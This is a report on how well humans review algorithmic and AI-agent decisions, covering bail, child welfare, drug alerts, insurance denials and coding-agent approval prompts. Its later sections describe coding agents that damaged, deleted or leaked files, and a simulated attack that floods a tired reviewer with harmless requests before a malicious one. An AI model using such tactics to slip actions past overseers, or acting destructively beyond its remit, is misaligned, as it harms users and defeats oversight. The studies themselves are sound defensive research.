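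The stronger group overrode the system about as often as the others, and its members had similar experience, politics and demographics. The only background that mattered was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the stronger group.

The two groups used the information in the risk score similarly. They differed in how they used the rest of the pretrial report, such as the defendant's address, details of the charges and warnings from the officer who prepared it. To test this, the researchers built models that predicted the judges' release decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added made their decisions less accurate.

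Several habits may explain why. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak sign of risk, and too little on the officer's warnings, which are a stronger one. They set money bail more often, while the stronger judges were more likely to require addiction treatment or counselling. The weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could observe these habits but not change them.

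Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk. The data therefore don't support the objection that the weaker judges may have been pursuing something other than low misconduct, such as racial fairness.

The setting may matter more. These judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and seldom included questions to the defendant, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't on paper. Judges who question defendants at length might learn more that is useful, but they might also hear more that misleads them.

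### When the system has made a mistake

The bail algorithm worked as its designers intended, but a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a fault that shows how reviewers respond when a system goes wrong. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the children will be placed outside the home or that someone will report concerns about them again. For a while, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

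De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that staff did not follow the scores blindly. Staff investigated cases with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether that score was correct. Among cases displaying a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. When they investigated cases in this range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

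Staff could recognize faulty scores because they had the information from the call and direct access to the county's records, which were correct. Many had also learned the job, including how to read those records, before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool displayed only a score, without the information behind it. Showing that information might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff not to check the original records.

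A later version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), is more cautious. It found that the fault did not affect cases at random. Cases with scores that were too low were riskier than other cases with the same true score. Staff may therefore have responded to an alarming call without suspecting that the score was wrong, which is still good judgement but is different from detecting an error. The county also learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated, so the data don't show any mistakes among the reports that staff set aside.

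The later analysis also found signs of automation bias. The tool displayed a flag for the cases with the highest predicted risk of placement, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of flagged cases overall in the 2020 analysis. But they seem to have investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Staff may have resisted wrong flags more than right ones but still followed some of them. The later analysis had only 41 wrongly flagged cases, too few to be sure.

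Staff decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the figures would have been 66% and 51% if the county had used the tool alone to select the same total number of cases. A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean better decisions, but the reduction came from staff using information other than the score, and they followed the tool equally closely for both groups.

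The findings of the Allegheny study and the bail study are compatible. The hotline staff brought their decisions closer to what the tool would have recommended if it had worked, whereas the judges had to improve on a tool that was working. People who can notice when a tool is malfunctioning can't necessarily make better decisions than a tool that works.

### Did the reviewer know something the system did not?

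In all four settings below, reviewers had information that the system lacked. The results depended on whether they based their overrides on that information.

| Setting | What the reviewer could know | Where overrides helped | Where they did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts | What suppliers hear about early demand | New parts | Mature and declining parts |
| Fashion prices | New trends | Overrides that forecasts rated highly | Overrides that forecasts rated poorly, at least in the smaller trial |
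| Bail | Details in the report that the risk score omits | About a tenth of judges | Most other judges |
| Child-welfare calls | The call and the correct records | Scores that were too low | Possibly, cases with a mistaken flag |

Extra information can hurt a decision if the reviewer gives it the wrong weight. The car-parts buyers are the clearest example. They had the same supplier contacts and the same right to override the software for all parts. What suppliers told them was most useful for new parts, but they overrode the software on old ones too. In the bail court, every judge could read the same kind of report, and most made worse decisions when they tried to improve on the algorithm.

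People seem to know better than a system most often in unusual cases. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis that includes a randomised field experiment on business-to-business prices, found that a model of the salesperson usually set more profitable prices than the salesperson did. Human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. A model learns from past cases, so it has less to learn from when similar cases are rare.

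A reviewer may also have a goal that the system leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Van Donselaar and others on shop managers who changed automatic stock orders. The managers considered the work of handling products in the shop, which the software did not include. A study that counted only the costs in the software's formula would have classed such overrides as mistakes. The bail study largely avoids this problem because the law gives the judges one goal, but few jobs have only one.

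People can also intervene in the wrong places. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an online experiment with 292 participants, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked people to choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant who was equally accurate. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. The chance to adjust made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but they were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations, and their decisions became less accurate overall. An organisation that adds a reviewer to make people accept an algorithm may therefore gain acceptance but get worse results. However, this was a prediction task without professional reviewers, so it is weak evidence about people with the buyers' contacts or the hotline staff's records.

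### How an average hides useful overrides

The average effect of overrides weights each kind by the share of profit it affects. Suppose new car parts bring in a tenth of the retailer's profit. If overrides raise profit from new parts by 23%, they add 2.3% to the total. If total profit still falls by 5.77%, overrides on other parts must cut the profit from those parts by about 9%. A manager who saw only the 5.77% loss and abolished all overrides would also lose the 2.3% gain. Accepting overrides only for new parts would keep that gain and avoid the loss on other parts.

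An average effect close to zero is just as ambiguous, because the overrides may have made no difference or good and bad ones may have offset each other. In Zalando's larger trial, blocking all overrides had no reliable effect on profit, but blocking the more promising half of them reduced profit on the affected products by 32%.

An organisation can use such a difference only if it can recognise the good overrides before it knows how they turn out. The age of a car part and a forecast profit margin are both known in time. The quality of a judge is harder to use, because the estimates for individual judges were noisy even with several hundred cases each. And if researchers divide the overrides in enough ways, some group will look good by chance. Zalando's ranking is fairly safe from this problem because it was based on forecasts, not trial results.

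The evidence is mixed on whether frequent overriding is a sign of poor judgment. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who frequently overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees. Among the bail judges, however, the frequency of overrides did not predict who made better decisions than the algorithm.

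## What happens when overriding is made harder or easier?

Whoever designs an approval step decides much of the effort and scrutiny that reviewers face when they override a decision. A hospital can let doctors dismiss a warning with one click or require them to phone the pharmacy first. An employer can log every override under the reviewer's name or keep no record. Such choices can greatly change the number of overrides, but their effect on quality is less clear.

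### A drug alert that doctors could hardly avoid

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of an alert against prescribing the two together. The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, the ordering software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. To override it, the prescriber had to telephone the pharmacy or state on screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, pharmacists telephoned prescribers to warn them of the danger, as they had before the trial.

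Prescribers in either group could end up speaking to a pharmacist by phone. Under the old practice the pharmacist had to make the call, but the alert left the call to the prescriber. A response counted as desirable if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were desirable after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the other group would have seen one. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then weakened, but the groups still differed at the end.

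The alert also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who should have had it as a preventive measure did not get it. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three days. The university's ethics board, which had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half the prescribers, then stopped the trial early.

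The trial's main measure counted a prescriber as responding as desired even if they gave up on a drug that the patient needed. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, and about one in 13 of them had treatment delayed or missed. Those patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. The researchers did not count the bleeds that the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

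A milder alert had no measurable effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a warning against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the new alert asked prescribers for a "reason for override". The comparison group saw a standard alert that needed no answer. Prescribers dropped the order after 25% of the new alerts and 28% of the standard ones. The confidence interval was wide enough to include a real effect in either direction.

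The two trials suggest that having to type a reason deters few people, while having to phone a pharmacist deters many. A phone call takes longer, and the pharmacist may disagree. But the trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a *hard stop* as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. The Philadelphia alert was nearly a hard stop, with an exception for pneumonia prevention. Most alerts are less restrictive, and the evidence for them is weaker than it first appears. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved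 prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised ones. Most of the studies did not report how patients fared. The review counts the Philadelphia trial as a success for prescribing and records the delayed treatments separately.

### What a higher cost filters out

Suppose doctors would override 100 alerts if nothing discouraged them, and 40 of those overrides would be right. The hospital then introduces a barrier that halves the number of overrides. The table shows two ways this could happen.

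| | Wrong overrides left | Right overrides left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Barrier that deters both kinds equally | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Barrier that deters mostly wrong ones | 15 | 35 | 70% |

The hospital's records would show 50 fewer overrides with either barrier. The first prevents 30 wrong overrides and blocks 20 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong override does more than two-thirds as much harm as blocking a right one. The second prevents 45 wrong overrides and blocks 5 right ones, so it is worthwhile even if a wrong override does only an eighth as much harm as blocking a right one.

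The threshold rule gives some reason to expect the second pattern. A reviewer who weighs the trouble of an override against the loss it prevents will first give up the overrides she is least sure of. If her confidence is a good guide, those that remain will be better on average. But her confidence may be misplaced, as it probably was for many of the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm. She may also not bear the loss herself. A busy doctor may skip the phone call an override requires, even when she is fairly sure the override is right, because it is the patient who goes without the drug.

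A designer can instead make overriding easy in cases where it is usually right. The Philadelphia alert did this for pneumonia prevention, and prescribers used the exception for only seven alerts, so it did not become a general way around the alert. Yet one of the four harmed patients needed the antibiotic for prevention, possibly of pneumonia, and still did not get it. The alert's main message directed prescribers to the pharmacy, and some may have overlooked the easier route.

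### Reasons, records and targets

In Poland's job centres, the software made overriding harder. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors had to type a justification to change the category the algorithm had given a job seeker. The software recorded the change, where the ministry could inspect it, and a message highlighted in green reminded counsellors of this. They changed only 0.58% of profiles.

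They evidently knew they could override the system, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and that 80% thought it should change, so the low rate does not imply satisfaction with the system.

Counsellors had very little time for each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. Spending two minutes justifying an override would have made it more than a third longer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give both the time and the possible inspection as reasons for the counsellors' reluctance to override. They had no comparable group of counsellors without these requirements, so it's unclear from the figures how much either mattered.

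The 0.58% also understates how much influence the counsellors had. The algorithm used the answers to 24 questions, and for 16 of them the counsellor chose from a fixed list that the job seeker could not see. When asked what made it hard to find work, some people said they were homeless, which was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the only problem. Others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. In one office, staff made sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score.

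A counsellor who shapes the answers can change the result without an official override, so she doesn't have to justify it. When official overrides are hard to make, reviewers may instead use their judgement at a stage that nobody records. The ministry then sees a low override rate and can't check whether the counsellors' choices were fair. The job seekers also had no right of appeal. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the conditions in which they work.

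A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found in a 2018 study that the law changed bail practice significantly but increased releases only slightly, and that judges drifted back to their old habits. The drug alert's effect faded in the same way. Perhaps judges came to treat giving a reason as a formality.

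Albright's study of bail recommendations, which also used Kentucky data, suggests another way to influence judges. A judge who follows an algorithm's advice to release someone can point to that advice if the defendant then commits a violent crime. The recommendation therefore makes agreeing less risky for her, even if the procedure for disagreeing stays the same. Her choice depends on how risky agreeing is compared with overriding, so a designer can discourage overrides by protecting judges who agree, as well as by making overrides harder.

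In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers at naviHealth pressed staff to meet a target, which was to keep patients' time in rehabilitation close to the length an algorithm predicted. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, managed care after hospital stays for private Medicare plans, which insure mostly older Americans. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Patients and their families sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

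If the reports are accurate, such a target would be harsher than a duty to give reasons. A judge with a good reason can satisfy that duty by writing it down, but an employee who correctly approves a longer stay moves further from her target even if she explains why.

### Feedback for Zara's managers

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, tried to reduce overrides without making them harder. During its clearance sales, one manager for each country decides every week how far to cut prices. In 2008 the company tested software that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue in the two test countries rose by 5.8%. When Zara introduced the software more widely, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of the software's recommendations in countries where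 Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

The managers still followed an old rule of thumb of cutting a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out before the sale ended. The software sometimes left stock unsold, because selling fewer items at a higher price can bring in more money. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that managers noticed unsold stock more than lost revenue, partly because the screen displayed stock figures prominently. The data fit this explanation, since each additional week that the stock was likely to last made a manager about one percentage point more likely to override the recommended price.

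Zara changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added the revenue each product group had earned so far, as a share of what the initial stock would have been worth at full price. This had no detectable effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. A manager with a score of 55, for example, could now compare it with the 60 she had reached by the same point a year earlier. After this change, acceptance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the countries with Zara's own stores.

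Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised trial. The comparison assumes that acceptance in the two kinds of country would otherwise have moved in parallel, and anything else that affected only franchises in 2012 would distort it. Acceptance rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had accepted the most. Part of this pattern might have appeared without any change to the screen, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next.

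Revenue, measured the same way, was also generally higher in the winter 2013 sale than in 2010. That fits the pilot's results, but fashions and economic conditions had also changed, and a higher total can't show which overrides the managers gave up.

Managers could still set another price with no more effort than before. The new figures changed what they knew about the results of their choices. The comparison with last year may also have added some pressure, but revenue already affected the managers' pay. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) gives further advice, such as explaining recommendations that contradict an established rule of thumb and showing what the software forecasts for each alternative.

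### Adjusting the result or the method

Another approach is to let people change the system's output a little. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which participants made forecasts and could choose to rely on an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could alter its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the permitted changes made little difference to their choice.

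A tight limit on adjustments reduces the damage from bad ones but also restricts good ones. If a reviewer can move a forecast by only 5 points, she can't make it more than 5 points worse, but she also can't fully correct a 30-point error. The limit therefore suits a system whose mistakes are mostly small. Allowing adjustments doesn't always improve accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the right to adjust made people choose an algorithm more often but made their decisions less accurate.

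Slight adjustments also seem to fail when the reviewer dislikes the result for personal reasons. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, published in *The Accounting Review*, in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a fictional employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating. They also varied whether the manager could adjust nothing, the final score, or the calculation behind it, by changing how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

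About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee. Being able to adjust the final score did not make managers more likely to use a low rating. When they had control over the calculation, 63% used a low rating, about the same as for a high one. Neither kind of control made a difference for high ratings.

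The researchers attribute the effect to managers' understanding of the algorithm. Managers who could change the weights felt they knew how it reached its score and trusted it more. Neither the time they spent trying out the weights nor a general sense of autonomy explained the result. A manager who understands a low score may also find it easier to defend to the employee, though she may still worry about their relationship.

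More managers using the algorithm doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ratings. A manager who wants to be kind can give more weight to whatever the employee does well, so the calculated rating is still lenient, much as the Polish counsellors could influence a category through the answers they entered. An organisation could guard against this by making managers choose the weights before they see any employee's score. But the experiment suggests that managers want to examine the method because the score is unwelcome, so choosing the weights in advance might do less to win their trust. The employee in the experiment was also fictional, so no manager had to give bad news to someone they would see again the next day.

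### Fewer overrides or better ones

Making overriding harder or easier mainly affects the number of overrides. The phone call in Philadelphia is the clearest case because the researchers assigned it at random, but it stopped some prescribers who should have gone ahead. None of the cases shows that making overriding harder, on its own, made the remaining overrides better. A trivial extra step, like typing a reason, may not even reduce the number of overrides.

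Reviewers are more likely to make better decisions when they have information that helps them judge their own decisions. At Zara, overrides fell and revenue rose after a meaningful comparison was introduced, but there is no proof that one caused the other. Giving managers control over an algorithm's calculation also made them more willing to accept unwelcome results, but no one has tested whether it improves their judgement.

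Making overrides harder could still improve decisions if the added effort depended on the case. The car-parts retailer, for instance, could ask its buyers for evidence of demand only when they override the software on older parts. A hospital could compare several versions of an alert by assigning them at random. Specialists who don't know which version the prescriber saw could then review both the overrides and the orders that prescribers abandoned. The comparison would need to count bleeds as well as delayed treatments, and run for more than three months, because the effect of the Philadelphia alert had begun to fade by then.

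## Do reviewers still examine proposals when there are many?

Making overrides easier achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the proposals. A busy reviewer can save a lot of time by not reading them, and the approval records don't show whether anyone did.

### Batch denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

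Cigna's software compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justified it. If the codes didn't match, the software proposed a denial. A doctor then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 cases took about ten seconds.

Doctors would spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Cigna's target in early 2022 was four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some of the company's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do the job well. Matching a cheap blood test to a diagnosis should take less time than that, but reading a patient's record takes more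 than 1.2 seconds.

Cigna's process discouraged individual review, so these doctors were not simply careless. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay these claims because processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth. Denying them saved money only if the review cost almost nothing. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more doctors. To override one denial, a doctor would have had to open the file, but signing the whole batch took one click. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

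Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, it said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different code, and Cigna says its own doctors have no incentive to deny claims. The statement doesn't address the 1.2 seconds. The 94% figure doesn't rebut the criticism, because the doctors signed only the denials.

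Nobody has published how many of the denials were wrong. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed for months over a $350 vitamin D test until an outside doctor found that he had needed it. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a small number of successful appeals would be weak evidence about the other denials. A simple matching rule might also be right most of the time, in which case the doctors' signatures added little, but little harm resulted.

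Patients have sued Cigna over its automated claim denials. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named patients, while allowing them to try again (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

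### One dangerous command per session

The Cigna records show how quickly the doctors decided but not what they missed. Measuring misses requires knowing in advance which proposals are bad. Anthropic measured them for Claude Code in the study it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

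The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

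Adding the tester to the classifier would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been equally likely to stop every command, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, rather than six. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too. This is the positive covariance in Ghanem's formula, and it makes a second reviewer less useful than expected from the separate error rates.

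The testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic didn't report how the vendor chose when to plant the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed the vendor would not let them do any harm. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results. These cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped harmless ones in the same sessions.

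People can do much better than 13.6%. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to review every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, though they had only 18 actions to judge and seven of them went too far. Reviewers who have just refused some requests have a reason to read the next one, whereas the Anthropic testers saw a single dangerous command among what may have been dozens of ordinary ones.

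Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users did have their own work at stake, but they also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

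### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue and automation bias both lead people to approve bad proposals, but only automation bias can affect a fresh reviewer's first decision.

If fatigue caused the entire fall from 17% to 5%, eliminating it would have raised the testers' overall detection rate from 13.6% to about 17%. They would still have approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Many of the early misses may be due to automation bias, but they may also be due to testers not understanding the command or not caring about the outcome. The study can't separate these causes.

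Researchers could measure fatigue by giving some reviewers a break, or fewer harmless requests, before showing all of them the same bad proposal. They could measure automation bias by telling half the reviewers that a proposal came from software and the other half that it came from a new colleague. They could test whether people understand a command by showing it on its own and asking what it would do.

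The two tendencies can also reinforce each other. After fifty correct proposals, a reviewer is tired of checking and has more reason to trust the system. Her trust may be sensible. If one proposal in 10,000 is bad and each takes a minute to read, she spends about 167 hours to find one error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would do, which she may not know.

### Why a rejection rate doesn't measure attention

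Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual permission requests, 39% against 3%, but a rejection rate mixes the reviewer's attention with the quality of what she sees. Let *b* be the share of proposals that deserve rejection, *h* the share of those that she rejects, and *f* the share of good proposals that she rejects by mistake. Her rejection rate is

R = *bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Only *h* and *f* describe the reviewer, and neither can be worked out from R alone. A perfect reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate. The two roster managers, for example, each changed ten shifts out of 200, but one was right to make those changes and the other was wrong.

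A programmer who rejects a plan because she prefers another approach has read at least part of it, but she might still have missed a step that would delete the wrong database.

Changes in the approval rate over time are equally hard to interpret. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests in August 2026, up from an earlier figure of 93%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have asked for fewer things that deserved a refusal.

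The rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. When a careful user silences only routine requests, her rejection rate rises because the remaining requests are riskier, even though she reads no more closely than before. Careless users who turn off all the prompts drop out of the figures.

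### What developers say they do

Two studies from 2026 asked developers directly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
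| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

About 77% also said they check more carefully when an agent's request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention when the risk is easy to see, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine.

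The interviews suggest that lack of time matters as well as fatigue. One developer with three hours to deliver some work said he wouldn't read anything, just test the result and ship it. Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show that the user was tired or in a hurry.

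*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how they review an agent's code with how they review its actions. Reviewing only the code can miss harmful actions, such as reading a password file. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

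The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes every developer who often waved through any one of seven types of action. The share of all developers who did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Letting an agent look things up online may be a reasonable choice.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

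Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. These developers may be more careful in general, or seeing exactly what will change may make checking easier.

Both studies rely on self-reports from unrepresentative samples, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Even honest answers can't show whether careful reading would have caught a dangerous command.

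### Damaged files and uninformative prompts

Some reviewers approve bad actions because the prompt doesn't tell them what will happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. A few reports involved both.

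For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command is short and familiar, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the user can't tell what it will do without opening the file. In the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

These numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because people report disasters but rarely report a prompt that worked. The reports suggest that reading prompts more carefully would have prevented only some of the damage, since in most of the 105 cases there was no prompt.

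Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, instead of approving commands one at a time and guessing at their effects. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before. The user still has to notice any bad change in the final list, which could be long.

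### How asking about everything could let more danger through

If attention runs out, each unnecessary request makes the reviewer worse at the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a program that gives each proposed action a risk score and asks a person about those above a threshold. The lower the threshold, the more often it asks. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on her ℓ-th request is

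r(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *C* is her capacity, the number of requests she can review before she starts to tire, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is her lowest possible reliability, which Turan sets at 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

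Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The results for a capacity of 25 were:

| | Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Safest threshold | 64% | 42% |
| Ask about everything | 100% | 57% |

At the safest threshold, the program clears some dangerous actions without asking, but the reviewer is less tired and catches more of the rest. If the reviewer never tired, asking about every action would be safest. Both percentages are high because the actions were deliberately hard to judge and most were dangerous.

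Suppose the only dangerous action is the last of 65 requests. The reviewer has a 20% chance of catching it. If a filter first clears 40 of the harmless actions, the dangerous one becomes her 25th request, and she is certain to catch it unless the filter has cleared it too. The filter improves safety as long as it would clear the dangerous action less than 80% of the time.

An attacker who controls what an agent reads could exploit the same mechanism by making the agent produce many harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, when a program requests approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A program that requests approval for 26% resists the attack until about 100 harmless actions, then begins to fail too.

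All these results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and no people took part in the study. Asking about everything is less safe in the model because reliability is assumed to fall steeply after a certain number of requests. If it fell only slightly, asking about everything could still be best. The reviewer in the model also never recovers, so a request after a night's sleep tires her as much as one that comes a second after the last. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and acknowledges that this is optimistic.

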